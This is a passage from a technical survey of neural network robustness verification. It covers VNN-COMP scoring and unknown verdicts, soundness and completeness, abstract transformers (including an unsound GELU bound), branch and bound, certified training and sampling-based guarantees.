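The other two pairs of networks are also undecided. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the ranges are 35.49% to 36.83% for CNN-7 and 34.60% to 35.92% for the wide version, so even timeout rates of about 1.3% leave the order of the two networks undecided. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding ranges are 27.81% to 30.17% and 28.35% to 32.36%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those queries would take almost 35 days to run one after another.

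A range is still enough to answer some questions. The claim "robust accuracy is at least 65%" is a pass for CNN-7 at 2/255 and unknown for the wide network, while "at least 75%" is a fail for both. Arora and Rao apply the same kind of rule to the share of a random system's possible runs that satisfy a property. The answer is true once enough runs are known to satisfy the property, and false once too many are known to violate it.

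These bounds hold only for the images checked. Kaulen's competition benchmark takes ten queries from each network, including three timeouts, so unknowns make up 30 percent of the benchmark, compared with 5 percent of the full set. The share of the benchmark that a tool solves therefore doesn't estimate any network's robust accuracy.

### Points for an unknown

VNN-COMP also assigns a score to unknowns, giving 0 points for an unknown, 10 for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses (93.75 percent) count as correct.

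The organisers can count a false verdict as correct, because they usually don't know the true answer. A false "unsat" can earn 10 points if no other tool refutes it. A tool that guesses "sat" is less likely to earn points, because a disputed "sat" needs a valid counterexample.

The risk of such a guess depends on the benchmark. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes about 18 percent of queries with known violations, to catch tools that return false proofs. A tool that answered "unsat" to everything would average 10 × 0.82 − 150 × 0.18 = −18.8 points per query. But a tool could search for witnesses first and guess "unsat" only where the search found nothing. If the search found more than about 70 percent of the violations, fewer than 1 in 16 of the remaining queries would have violations, and guessing "unsat" on them would gain points on average. So the penalty alone does not make "unknown" the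 best answer for an undecided query.

Guessing "unsat" after a failed search is riskier when violations are hard to find. Some of the 60 queries in soundnessbench contain counterexamples designed to be hard for standard searches, such as projected gradient descent, to find. A tool that guessed "unsat" whenever its search failed would lose 150 points on each of these queries that another tool refuted. By contrast, a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image model, excludes most images with violations, which its proposers found by running a strong attack beforehand. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

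The final ranking also depends on which benchmarks the unknowns fall in. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's results. If the best tool solves everything, one unknown lowers a tool's score by 8.3 points on a benchmark with 12 queries and by less than 0.1 on the largest, which has 1,080. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, settled 2,048 queries in the main track and NNV settled 1,991. The organisers listed no incorrect answers for either, yet NNV finished ahead, with 1,149.5 points to 1,000.5, because its answers were spread over more benchmarks.

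## Soundness: what a definite verdict guarantees

The ranges for robust accuracy hold only if every pass and every fail behind them is correct. A checker that guarantees this is sound. Because the two verdicts make different claims, soundness has two parts:

- A checker is sound for pass if, whenever it returns pass, every input in the region satisfies the property.
- A checker is sound for fail if, whenever it returns fail, at least one input in the region violates the property.

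A checker can be sound for one definite verdict and not the other. The method used by SobolBox, the sampling tool from the 2026 competition, is sound for fail because it supplies a witness when it reports a violation, but unsound for pass because it bases its passes on sampled outputs. Soundness here concerns the model as a mathematical function, so rounding and programming errors can still make a verdict false in practice.

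Neither condition restricts when a checker may return unknown. A program that returns unknown for every query is sound, because it never returns a pass or fail that could be wrong. A program that always returns fail is sound for pass, because it never returns pass. A checker's usefulness therefore also depends on how many properties it can settle, which is a matter of completeness.

### Why a pass is correct

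Write the network as a sequence of operations F1, F2, ..., Fn. Let S0 be the input region X, and let Si be the set of all values that the network can produce after i operations, so that Sn = f(X). The checker starts from a description z0 that covers X. It then applies one abstract transformer per operation, which gives z1, z2 and so on up to zn. Each transformer meets the containment requirement F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)). The proof follows the network one operation at a time:

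1. At the start, the description covers the region: S0 ⊆ γ(z0).
2. Suppose the description still covers all the real values after i − 1 operations: Si−1 ⊆ γ(zi−1).
3. Applying an operation to a larger set can't produce fewer results, so Si = Fi(Si−1) ⊆ Fi(γ(zi−1)).
4. By the containment requirement, Fi(γ(zi−1)) ⊆ γ(zi). Together with step 3, this gives Si ⊆ γ(zi), so the description still covers everything after i operations.
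5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 up to the last operation gives f(X) ⊆ γ(zn).
6. If every output in γ(zn) has a positive margin, then so does every output in f(X), and the pass is correct.

In the small network from the first section, the box for a and b includes the pair a = 2, b = 2, which no input produces. Step 3 carries this impossible pair forward, which is why the box's bound on a + b was too high. Impossible values like these enlarge the set that must be safe, so they can prevent a pass but can't cause a false pass. Boumazouza and colleagues call this kind of verification "sound but conservative".

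The proof holds only if every transformer meets the requirement. If one leaves out a single real value, step 4 fails at that layer, and later layers cannot detect the loss.

A fail with a witness doesn't depend on any of this. Anyone can confirm it by checking that the witness lies in the region and running the model on it. When a checker instead derives fail from an upper bound U ≤ 0, the verdict relies on the same six steps. The region must also contain at least one input, because on an empty region the bound would hold but no violating input would exist.

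A pass is harder to confirm than a fail. The competition currently accepts an "unsat" answer without a proof, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Checking transformers written by a language model

Most designers of abstract transformers have proved the containment requirement by hand. Gu and colleagues, who generate their transformers with a language model, check it with a solver where they can.

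One example of an unsound rule involves HardSigmoid, which equals 0 below −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1 from there. The language model Llama 4 Maverick proposed a DeepPoly rule for intervals that extend past both bends. The rule used the line from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end as both the lower and the upper bound, but no single line can match a curve with two bends. On [−4, 4] this line is x/8 + 0.5, which gives 0.875 at x = 3. HardSigmoid gives 1 there, so the rule leaves out a real output.

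The method measures how far a proposed transformer is from being sound by comparing it with the true function at sample points, with more weight where the function is steep. The language model receives this score and the counterexamples, then proposes another transformer. The samples only guide the search, because a finite sample can't prove that a transformer is sound. The method accepts a HardSigmoid rule only if ProveSound, a tool built on the general-purpose solver Z3, proves it sound.

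The search can also fail. Each improvement has to lower the cost by more than 0.0001, so a proposal with a cost of 0.023 can go through at most 230 improvements before it is sound. But the language model is not guaranteed to find the next improvement. If it runs out of attempts, the program returns the best unsound proposal, marked as a failure.

A transformer with a cost of 0 can still be too loose to be useful. For the sigmoid function on intervals that contain 0, GPT-5 proposed the constant bounds 0 and 1, which hold on every interval. Gu and colleagues therefore measured precision separately, as the share of correctly classified test images that a checker can certify with the new transformers. On MNIST networks with three layers of 100 units, the share was 94 percent with the GELU activation function and 14 percent with ELU.

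Z3 can't directly handle GELU, ELU or the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked these transformers by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly assumes that GELU never decreases as its input grows, and so takes the output bounds from its values at the two ends of the input interval. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. On [−3, 1], the two ends give bounds of about −0.004 and 0.84, but the value at x = −1 is about −0.16, which is below the lower bound.

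Bounding GELU by its values at the ends of the input interval could produce a false pass. Suppose the margin is GELU(x) + 0.1 and the interval starts at −3 and contains −1. The lower bound on the margin is then L = 0.096, so the verdict is pass, although the margin at x = −1 is about −0.06. The result on [−3, −1] is worse, because GELU's lower bound of −0.004 is above its upper bound of −0.16. No number satisfies both bounds, so every property is true of the resulting empty set.

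The linear bounds in the same rule are correct. A designer could repair the interval bounds by using the larger of the two endpoint values as the upper bound, and −0.17 as the lower bound whenever the interval contains the point where GELU reaches its minimum. Gu and colleagues report certification rates of up to 100 percent for GELU networks. If their code uses the bounds as described, some of those passes may be false.

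LinSyn, an earlier tool that Gu and colleagues mention, produces linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions and verifies those bounds with a different solver, dReal.

### False positives and false negatives

Descriptions of soundness can seem to contradict each other because "positive" has two meanings. In static analysis, which checks ordinary programs for bugs without running them, a positive is an alarm. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues explain in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* that a sound analyser catches all true alarms but often reports false ones too, so soundness here means "no false negatives". In classifier certification, the natural choice of positive is the certificate, so soundness means "no false positives".

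| | Static analysis | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | an alarm | a certificate (pass) |
| Error that soundness rules out | a violation without an alarm: false negative | a certificate despite a violation: false positive |
| Error that soundness allows | an alarm without a violation: false positive | no certificate although the property holds: false negative |

Both columns describe the same guarantee. The error that it rules out is clearing a model when some input violates the property.

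However, an analyser that computes only over-approximations raises an alarm whenever it can't prove the property, so its alarms include cases that a three-valued checker would report as unknown rather than fail. For the earlier margin b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at b = 1.5, a static analyst would call the undecided result a false alarm, but a verdict of unknown can't be false because it doesn't claim that the property holds or fails. Requiring no false alarms is therefore much stronger than requiring soundness for fail.

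### This model, this region, this property

A sound pass holds for one function, one set of inputs and one condition on the outputs. It can still mislead someone who cares about a different question.

A classifier could ignore its input and always give class 0 a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0. If the intended class is the model's own answer, the margin is 1 everywhere, so this classifier is provably robust on every region. But on a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right only 10 percent of the time. Published results would show this if they reported certified accuracy, which is counted over all test images and would also be 10 percent. The precision measure of Gu and colleagues could still be 100 percent, because it counts only images that the network already classifies correctly.

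Training for provable robustness can involve a milder form of this trade-off. In Kaulen's benchmark, the CNN-7 meant to withstand changes of up to 2/255 correctly classifies 83.54% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Ladner and colleagues report only 57.19% for the CNN-7 meant to withstand changes of up to 8/255.

A wrong answer can also be provably stable. Suppose a network classifies an image of a 7 as a 1, and 1 has the highest score throughout the region. The right verdict is pass if the intended class is 1 and fail if it is 7. The pass shows only that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake.

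Plausible inputs may lie outside the region. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests classifiers that recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera. Its regions cover camera movements of, for example, 0.01 millimetres or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A robot in ordinary use would move its camera much further, and a pass doesn't cover the images it would then record. The region also contains images that no camera movement produces, because each pixel can vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement. A fail could therefore come from an image that the camera would never record.

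Larger regions often cannot be proved safe. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on a task as complex as classifying ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even robustly trained models may have provably safe regions spanning only a few pixels.

Regions are harder still to define for text. One of the two classifiers in the safeNLP benchmark is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. To form a region, the benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. A pass covers every point in the box, but someone could phrase the same question in a way that falls outside it. The pass also doesn't cover the conversion into numbers, which happens outside the verified network.

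The verified model may be a substitute for the original system. The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, which existing checkers handle poorly, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace them. A pass holds for this larger network, but not necessarily for the original tree. In another benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, and the verified model includes an image generator in place of the camera. A pass covers the images that this generator produces, which may differ from those a camera would record.

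Some queries cover every state of a system within fixed limits on each quantity, as in the cersyve benchmark for control systems. But the verified network has to include a model of how the system moves, so a pass is only as relevant to the physical system as that model is accurate. In a similar benchmark about the stability of a quadrotor drone, the model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion.

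### Guarantees that rest on samples

Other methods offer guarantees in similar words, but they rely on random samples and can be wrong even if every calculation is exact.

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when random noise disturbs x. The noise for each input value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least p at x, and p is above 1/2, a theorem guarantees that g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

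r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Computing the exact probability is infeasible for a large network, so the method estimates it. It first picks a candidate class from a small sample, then computes a lower limit for p from a second sample. The limit exceeds p with probability at most α, an error rate chosen in advance. If the limit is above 1/2, the method certifies the radius, and otherwise it abstains. For example, suppose that σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and f gives the candidate class for all of 1,000 noisy copies of x. The lower limit is then 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, and the certified radius is about 1.23.

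Like a pass, this certificate covers every input within the radius. An unrepresentative sample can make it false, with probability at most α for each certificate. For 10,000 images at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. The certificate also applies only to g, so the original classifier f may still change its prediction within the radius. A system that uses g in practice must also estimate g's prediction from samples, which adds another chance of error. An abstention corresponds to unknown because it establishes nothing about robustness.

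NNV and its successor n2v both offer a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives a different kind of guarantee. According to NNV's developers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, this mode handles larger networks and inputs better but can provide only probabilistic guarantees.

In its basic form, the method starts with a predicted set of outputs. It then draws fresh random inputs from the region, runs the model on them and measures how far each output falls outside the set. Suppose it draws 999 inputs and widens the set just enough to include all their outputs. The output for one more input from the same distribution then lies in the widened set with probability at least 999/1,000, averaged over all possible draws. The tool can then check whether the widened set is safe.

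The resulting claim is about a random input, whereas robustness is about every input. If the margin is again b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but with b = 0.999, the violating inputs all lie within 0.001 of the two ends and make up 0.1 percent of the region. A random input then has a positive margin with a probability of at least 99 percent, but the robustness claim is false. An attacker would choose an input at one of the ends, not a random one. A correct smoothing certificate has no such exceptions within its radius, while a correct claim from conformal prediction may have them.

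The competition's scoring has no separate category for a probabilistic pass. The organisers list no incorrect answers for NNV or n2v, but the published totals don't show how many of their "unsat" answers came from the conformal mode.

SobolBox's developer uses the term "high-confidence" but gives no error probability. The developer assumes that any violations most likely occur near the highest and lowest outputs. If the search for these extremes misses a narrow dip in the margin, an "unsat" answer can be wrong.

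For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never answers "unsat". The developer's reason is that a random search can't prove that a property holds everywhere. The same objection applies to the "unsat" answers the tool gives for other networks.

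## Why a check returns unknown, and how refinement settles it

When a sound checker returns unknown for a true claim, this is usually because its bounds are too loose. One example is the earlier margin m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], which is never below 0.5.

Intervals give L = −0.5, because they allow both ReLU terms to be 1 at once. Refinement can prove the claim in two ways:

- The checker can switch to linear bounds, which give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When it adds them, x cancels and the sum is at most 1, so L = 0.5.
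- It can keep the intervals and split the region at 0. On [0, 1] the term ReLU(−x) is 0 and the other is at most 1, so L = 0.5. The piece [−1, 0] gives the same result, and since both pieces pass, the whole region does.

The linear bounds retain the fact that one term can be large only where the other is small. Splitting makes that fact unnecessary if the cut is in a useful place. A cut at 0.5 would leave the piece [−1, 0.5] undecided, because L = 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0 there.

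### Where precision is lost

Linear bounds keep track of relations through every affine step, so their errors come only from unstable ReLUs. A ReLU is unstable on a region if its input v can be either negative or positive there. A stable ReLU needs no approximation, because it returns v if v is never negative and 0 if v is never positive. For an unstable ReLU with v in [l, u], the upper line is exact at l and u, and its error is largest at v = 0, where it gives −lu/(u − l) instead of 0. That error is 0.5 for [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2].

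The competition's relusplitter benchmark makes queries harder by adding unstable ReLUs. Its proposers rewrite a network to compute the same function with fewer stable units, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. In an example with numbers chosen here, a unit's input v lies in [1, 3], so the unit returns v. One way to rewrite the network is to replace the unit with 2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v), which has the same value but contains two unstable ReLUs. A verifier using linear bounds may then prove only that the result is at most (v + 3)/2. At v = 1, this bound is 2, while the true value is 1. On this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties and SuperSimple proved 28.

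Errors also grow with depth. Suppose an affine layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), and the next layer does the same to its inputs. Together the two layers double each number, so inputs in [−1, 1] end up in [−2, 2]. Interval analysis doubles the range at each layer, giving [−4, 4]. After ten such layers the true range is [−32, 32] and the interval range is [−1024, 1024].

Linear bounds are exact on that example, but they compound errors in a different way. A bound that is too wide in one layer widens [l, u] in the next, which increases the error at each unstable ReLU there. It can also make the checker treat a ReLU as unstable when its input never changes sign.

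Larger regions have a similar effect. If x ranges over [−r, r] in the example above, the smallest margin is 1.5 − r, while intervals give 1.5 − 2r. The claim is true for every r below 1.5, but intervals prove it only for r below 0.75.

### The limit on relaxing one ReLU at a time

A convex method that treats each ReLU separately can do no better than the triangle described earlier, which is the tightest convex cover of a single ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this best case would help. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and some for robustness. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap that existing checkers had left between the images they could prove robust and those that an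 attack could not break.

The small network in the first section shows where the limit comes from. It computes a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Let the margin be 2.6 − a − b. Since a + b is at most 2, the smallest margin is 0.6. But at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs receive an input of 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. A method that uses only the two triangles must therefore allow a + b = 3, so its lower bound on the margin cannot exceed −0.4.

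Multi-neuron methods bound several ReLUs together. In this example they can use the constraint

a + b ≤ x1 + 1

If both ReLUs are positive, their sum is 2x1, which is at most x1 + 1 because x1 ≤ 1. If only one is positive, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and neither exceeds x1 + 1. If both are 0, the sum is 0, which is at most x1 + 1 because x1 ≥ −1. So a + b is at most x1 + 1, which is at most 2, and this proves the claim.

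The improvement depends on using the relationship between the ReLUs' inputs. Here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both equal 2. If the checker used only the fact that each lies in [−2, 2], bounding the ReLUs together would add nothing to the two triangles. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that k-ReLU, the first multi-neuron method, is in some cases no better than the triangle. Joint bounds also take a lot of computation. A group of k ReLUs can have up to 2^k combinations of signs, and 100 unstable ReLUs already form 4,950 pairs, so a tool has to choose which groups to bound.

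*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a method that overcomes the limit while still handling one ReLU at a time. The method bounds each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the example, x1 ≤ 1 implies a ≤ 1 + x2 and b ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 2, the same bound that the joint constraint gives.

### Branch and bound

When tighter bounds are not enough, most strong checkers use branch and bound, the loop of splitting and bounding described earlier for α,β-CROWN. The checker drops the parts that pass, splits the undecided ones again, and returns fail as soon as it finds a witness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines each subproblem as a part of the input region and a list of ReLUs whose signs the checker has fixed. A split either cuts the input region or fixes one more sign.

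The margin 2.6 − a − b takes two sign splits if the checker uses linear bounds:

| Piece | Bound on a + b | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2, at most 3 | −0.4 | split on the sign of x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | a = 0 and b ≤ 2, so at most 2 | 0.6 | pass |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, at most 3 | −0.4 | split on the sign of x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1, at most 2 | 0.6 | pass |
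| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2, at most 2 | 0.6 | pass |

Cutting the inputs also works. If the checker cuts x1 at 0, the half with negative x1 passes with L of about 1.27, and the other half remains undecided at about −0.07. Cutting that half at x2 = 0 gives two quarters with L = 0.1, and both pass. If the checker cuts x2 first, both halves are undecided at −0.07. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) warns that cutting different inputs can give vastly different improvements.

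A sign constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cuts the square diagonally, so the piece is no longer a box. α,β-CROWN handles such constraints with a multiplier, the β in its name. Suppose the lower bound on some margin is 0.5 + x1 + x2, which falls to −1.5 on the full square. On the piece where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, subtracting β(x1 + x2) with any β ≥ 0 never raises the expression, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original. With β = 1 the result is 0.5 everywhere. The checker can still compute over the whole box, and an optimiser chooses β.

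The number of pieces depends heavily on which ReLU the checker splits, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats this choice as decisive for scaling. Tools also try to discard pieces early. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of Clip-and-Verify, a method that removes parts of a piece that cannot contain a violation. The team says it can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when checking the stability of neural network controllers.

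Choosing what to split matters in model checking too. Onderka and Ratschan start with every input bit unknown, then split selected bits into 0 and 1 until the verdict is known. In their example, a simplified landing-gear controller has a fault that can leave the gear permanently retracted. One well-chosen input split proved that the fault exists, whereas an older method that splits states needed several.

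### When splitting must end

Splitting on signs always ends for a ReLU network if the checker can compute exactly and has enough time and memory. With n unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^n combinations of signs, and the checker can drop any that no input produces. Once every sign is fixed, the margin is an affine function on a piece described by linear inequalities, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. If the minimum is above 0, the piece passes. Otherwise the input that attains it is a witness. PyRAT's developers accordingly claim that their zonotope-based checker always gives "a true or false result given enough time" on ReLU networks.

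Cutting inputs in half may never settle the query when two classes tie exactly. Let x range over [0, 1] and let the margin be ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x), which is the distance from x to 1/3. The claim is false only at x = 1/3. However often the checker halves the region, one piece still contains 1/3 and has L = 0. The cuts fall at 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on, never at 1/3, so the process continues forever unless the search for a witness happens to try 1/3. Splitting on signs settles the query after at most two splits. Halving eventually succeeds if the smallest margin is above 0, because interval bounds approach the exact values as the pieces shrink. It also succeeds if the smallest margin is below 0 and the checker tests a point in every piece, because the violations fill a small area that one of those points will eventually hit.

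The guarantee for sign splitting has little practical value when n is large, since 30 unstable ReLUs allow more than a billion combinations. With input splitting, the number of pieces depends on the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into eight parts gives 32,768 pieces, and *Bridging Control* describes tens of thousands of pieces as acceptable on a GPU. Cutting each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image once would give 2^784 pieces. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU signs on larger networks.

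No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that verifying such networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for all of them would also solve many other problems that researchers believe are intractable. The competition's sat_relu benchmark, for example, turns logical formulas into networks with one input per variable. The unit ReLU(x2 − x1) can encode the condition "x1 or not x2", because when each input is 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is positive for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so a second output can rule out fractional inputs. The query then has a witness exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

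Individual queries can be much easier than the worst case. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 sat_relu queries, whose formulas have up to 100 variables. Queries in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which covers networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, originally took seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

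### Training a model that is easier to check

A developer can also use certified training, which aims to produce a model for which coarse bounds are enough. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss computed from its scores on the training images. Certified training computes a region around each image, finds lower bounds on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score in that region, and reduces a loss based on those bounds. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of this kind are based on interval bounds.

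The formulas for intervals show what training has to change. If a layer's inputs have centres μ and radii r, an affine step with weights W and constants c gives

new centres = Wμ + c, new radii = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Because the signs disappear, the radii add up even where the real effects would cancel. Training on these bounds therefore favours weights that keep the radii small.

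This can reduce accuracy. Give the example network an adjustable weight w, so that its margin is 1.5 − w(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)). On [−1, 1] the interval bound is 1.5 − 2w, which is −0.5 at w = 1 and 0.1 at w = 0.7, so the smaller weight gives a pass without any splitting. But suppose an input at x = 1.6, outside the region, belongs to the rival class. The network classifies it correctly at w = 1, where the margin is −0.1, but misclassifies it at w = 0.7, where the margin is 0.38, because the smaller weight makes the network less sensitive to real evidence as well as to small disturbances.

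Some methods limit the drop in accuracy by giving interval bounds only part of the weight in training. The networks in Kaulen's certified-training benchmark come from one such method, MTL-IBP, which combines the interval loss with a loss from attacks. Verifying these networks still requires splitting. On the benchmark's 60 queries, which Kaulen selected to include many hard ones, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and refuted 11. SuperSimple also refuted 11 but proved none.

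### How much splitting helped in 2026

SuperSimple, which does not split, proved 1,438 fewer properties in the regular track than α,β-CROWN (544 against 1,982). Several other differences contributed to this gap:

- SuperSimple ran without a GPU.
- On eight of the 24 benchmarks, the organisers list no results for SuperSimple. α,β-CROWN proved 375 properties there.
- The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude queries that plain CROWN can prove, which is the first method that SuperSimple tries. α,β-CROWN proved 266 properties on these two, and SuperSimple none.

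That leaves 797 proofs on the other 14 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN has methods besides splitting, including extra constraints that tighten its bounds and an exact solver for small networks. But hardware probably mattered little on the smallest networks, because their bounds take so little time to compute. Another entrant, Agate, is a useful comparison on those networks because it combines plain interval bounds with input splitting.

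| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple: linear bounds, no splitting | Agate: intervals, input splitting | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 85 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 161 | 162 | 418 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 0 | 25 |
| malbeware | about 4,000 | 120 | 0 | 121 |

The numbers count the properties proved. With five inputs, splitting more than made up for Agate's coarser bounds. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, Agate proved nothing, and all 254 of its proofs in the track came from benchmarks with at most 100 inputs. A bug made many of Agate's counterexamples invalid and ruined its score, but its developer traced the bug to the code that writes them out, not the code that proves properties.

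Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combined linear bounds, branch and bound and GPUs. Vibecheck, which finished second with 1,947 proofs, uses this combination. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### Larger networks

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a query is. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the regular track, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

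A verifier can run out of memory before precision becomes the problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations need all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. Storing one coefficient for every pair of units between two layers of 100,000 units would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin took two methods used to train large models on several GPUs and adapted them to the software behind α,β-CROWN.

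Scepter, described in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), instead reduces the work by taking advantage of patterns in the coefficients. Many coefficients are zero or repeated, and which ones usually depends on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input region. For example, after two convolutions that each read three neighbouring values, an output depends on at most five neighbouring inputs, whatever the weights are. Scepter works out these patterns once and generates code that it can reuse for new regions, whereas other programs work them out again in every analysis, often while the GPU sits idle.

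Scepter ran DeepPoly to completion on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. None of the other DeepPoly programs in the comparison completed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. A completed run produces bounds, but they may still be too loose to prove anything. In exact arithmetic, Scepter's bounds are the same as those of the program it replaces, so it cannot turn an unknown into a pass without further refinement. It does make refinement faster. With a limit of 25 seconds per query, the same input-splitting procedure proved 68 properties with Scepter that it timed out on with auto_LiRPA, the library that SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use.

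Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, remain difficult to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties, while another tool, ACT, reported a pass on all 200. ACT's result needs independent confirmation, because this benchmark contains few known violations that could expose a false pass, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid witness.

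*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested queries about a single attention layer in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), not the model's final output. For changes of up to 0.005 to the layer's input, intervals certified 8.5 percent of the queries and CROWN certified 0.2 percent. CROWN's linear bounds can be looser than intervals because each is a single line. For a ReLU with input v in [−1, 2], for instance, the linear lower bound v can fall to −1, while the interval lower bound is 0.

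The paper's method certified 85.4 percent of the queries, but sampling and attacks found only 44.8 percent to be stable. A sound method cannot certify more queries than are stable, so either the two percentages measure different properties or some certificates are false. Duong, Le and Nguyen have also proposed an abstract domain for larger GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (2026).

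## Completeness of a checker and of an abstraction

Given exact arithmetic and enough time, a checker that splits on ReLU signs settles every query about a ReLU network. Researchers call such a checker complete, though some use the word for a weaker guarantee. In the theory of abstract interpretation, "complete" describes a domain, not a checker.

### Passing every true property and always deciding

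A checker is complete for pass if it returns pass for every property that holds. A checker always decides if every run ends in pass or fail. Neither guarantee excludes wrong verdicts, as some simple programs show:

| Program | Sound | Complete for pass | Always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns pass for everything | no | yes | yes |
| Returns fail for everything | no | no | yes |
| Returns unknown for everything | yes | no | no |
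| Searches for a witness and returns pass if it finds none | no | yes | yes |
| Interval bounds on the whole region | yes | no | no |
| Interval bounds, halving the region until the query is settled | yes | yes | no |
| Splitting on ReLU signs, with linear programming on each piece | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows assume exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

The attack search is trivially complete for pass. If the property holds, the region contains no witness, so the search finds none and the program returns pass. But the program also returns pass whenever the search misses a witness, so with SuperSimple's search it would have returned at least 45 false passes on soundnessbench.

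A sound checker that always decides is also complete for pass, because it cannot return fail for a true property. The converse does not hold, because on a closed box halving eventually proves every true property but can continue forever on a false one, as in the previous section's example of a tie at x = 1/3.

If a sound checker is complete for pass and always stops, an unknown verdict means that the property is false, because a true property would have passed. Under Ranzato and Zanella's definition of completeness for support vector machines, the checker may answer "don't know" only if the region contains two inputs that the model puts in different classes. If a complete method returns unknown because it ran out of time, the verdict does not show whether the property is true.

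### When computing with descriptions loses nothing

A complete abstraction, in the sense of Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari, is a domain in which computing with descriptions gives the same result as describing the exact answer. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), write the condition as α ∘ f = f# ∘ α, which means that for every set X

α(f(X)) = f#(α(X))

The left side applies f to the exact set and then uses α to describe the result, while the right side uses α to describe the set first and then applies f# to that description. Soundness requires only that the right side cover the left.

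The interval analysis of m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] violates this equation. The exact range, [0.5, 1.5], is already an interval, so the left side equals it. The right side is [−0.5, 1.5].

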